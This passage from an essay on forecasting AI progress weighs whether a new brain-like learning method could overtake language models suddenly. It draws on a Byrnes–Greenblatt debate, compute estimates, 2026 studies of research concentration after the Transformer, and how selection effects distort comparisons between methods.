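Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a weaker and less efficient version would almost certainly come first. Developers would run it on huge clusters of computers long before it could run on one machine, and would combine it with language models as soon as that helped. A simple central idea doesn't guarantee fast progress either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing one took many years. Another commenter pointed out that evolution builds brains through small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's method probably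 has parts that would be useful separately. Byrnes doubts this, because several parts may have to work together before a machine can do anything that language models can't.

Much of the disagreement is about how much computing the first working version would need. Greenblatt estimated from AlphaGo Zero's training that going from a skilled player to one far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. If the first version already filled the largest data centres, and computing for training kept growing about fivefold a year, that increase would take roughly two to three and a half years. But Byrnes thinks the method could run on something like a single gaming graphics card. In that case, 300 times as much computing would already be available, so progress would not have to wait for computing to grow.

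The history of neural networks is closer to Greenblatt's account. Neural networks were reading cheques and playing backgammon long before 2012, so observers could have studied weaker versions of the technology. The history of nuclear weapons is closer to Byrnes's account, since nobody saw a series of gradually stronger atomic bombs before 1945.

The mathematics results of 2026 weaken Byrnes's premise that the abilities of language models come almost entirely from imitation and will level off near existing human knowledge. He used the Riemann hypothesis, now proved with the help of Claude, to illustrate how a simple solution might stay hidden for a very long time. The results make it more likely that language models will keep improving, or will find the next method themselves. But they also make early warning harder, because the more language models can do, the longer a rival method will look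 unimpressive beside them.

Observers who take Byrnes seriously should therefore look at how fast a method learns, even when its scores are low. They could check whether it needs less experience than established methods to learn a new skill, or improves faster with more computing power. Citation patterns might also give early warning. Gracia describes work by analysts at the US National Institutes of Health, who found a pattern that appeared on average more than five years before the papers announcing 21 prize-winning breakthroughs. However, the analysts started from known successes, so it isn't clear how often the same pattern appears without a breakthrough following.

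### When one method receives most of the effort

Early signs of a new method may also be hard to find because few people are working on anything new. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. It took the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and measured how unequally researchers used them, on a scale from 0 (all equally common) to 1 (extreme concentration). Concentration stayed flat until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years.

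Researchers moved towards AI as well. Of 918,862 switches between AI, computer systems and theory, 53.81% ended in AI. Many researchers also left AI. Their moves could account for up to 46.19% of the switches, so the net movement towards AI may have been as small as 8% of the total.

Lu and colleagues conclude that each breakthrough attracts so much attention that it uses up the variety of ideas from which the next one could come. They counted each noun that appeared in at least ten papers a year as an idea. New ideas became more common after AlexNet and after the Transformer, then less common. The number of ideas in use also fell below what a fitted growth curve predicted, modestly after AlexNet and more sharply after the Transformer. They report the same cycle in structural biology.

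The evidence that attention has narrowed is stronger than the evidence that ideas are running out. Researchers can stop using a word without abandoning the idea behind it, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few years of data on language models to be sure. Nobody can observe what the field would have produced without the Transformer. The results do show that a general measure of attention can fail, since it didn't change in 2012, when the best specialists in image recognition were about to change their methods. Lu and colleagues think that neither publication data nor peer review can reliably identify the next breakthrough.

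When most teams work on one method, it looks more widely useful relative to its rivals than it really is. Suppose 1,000 teams each try the dominant method on a different task and 5% succeed, while 20 teams try a rival and 25% succeed. The dominant method improves 50 tasks and the rival only five, although each attempt with the rival was five times as likely to work. Observers should therefore record failed attempts as well as successes, and count gains per attempt or per dollar. These measures may still flatter the rival, because the few teams working on it may have picked the tasks that suit it best.

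A new method can also lose to an old one simply because the old one has been refined for longer. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) describes a project in which each new version had to beat the best one so far. The range of ideas widened, with 37 new families of changes in 14 later runs compared with 10 in 15 earlier ones. But every alternative, including several large neural networks, lost to the design that the project had been refining for weeks, and all 40 later entries descended from that design. The proposed remedy is to give new approaches a protected period of tuning before comparing them with the established one. In AI as a whole, that would mean paying people to spend months improving methods that currently perform worse than established ones.
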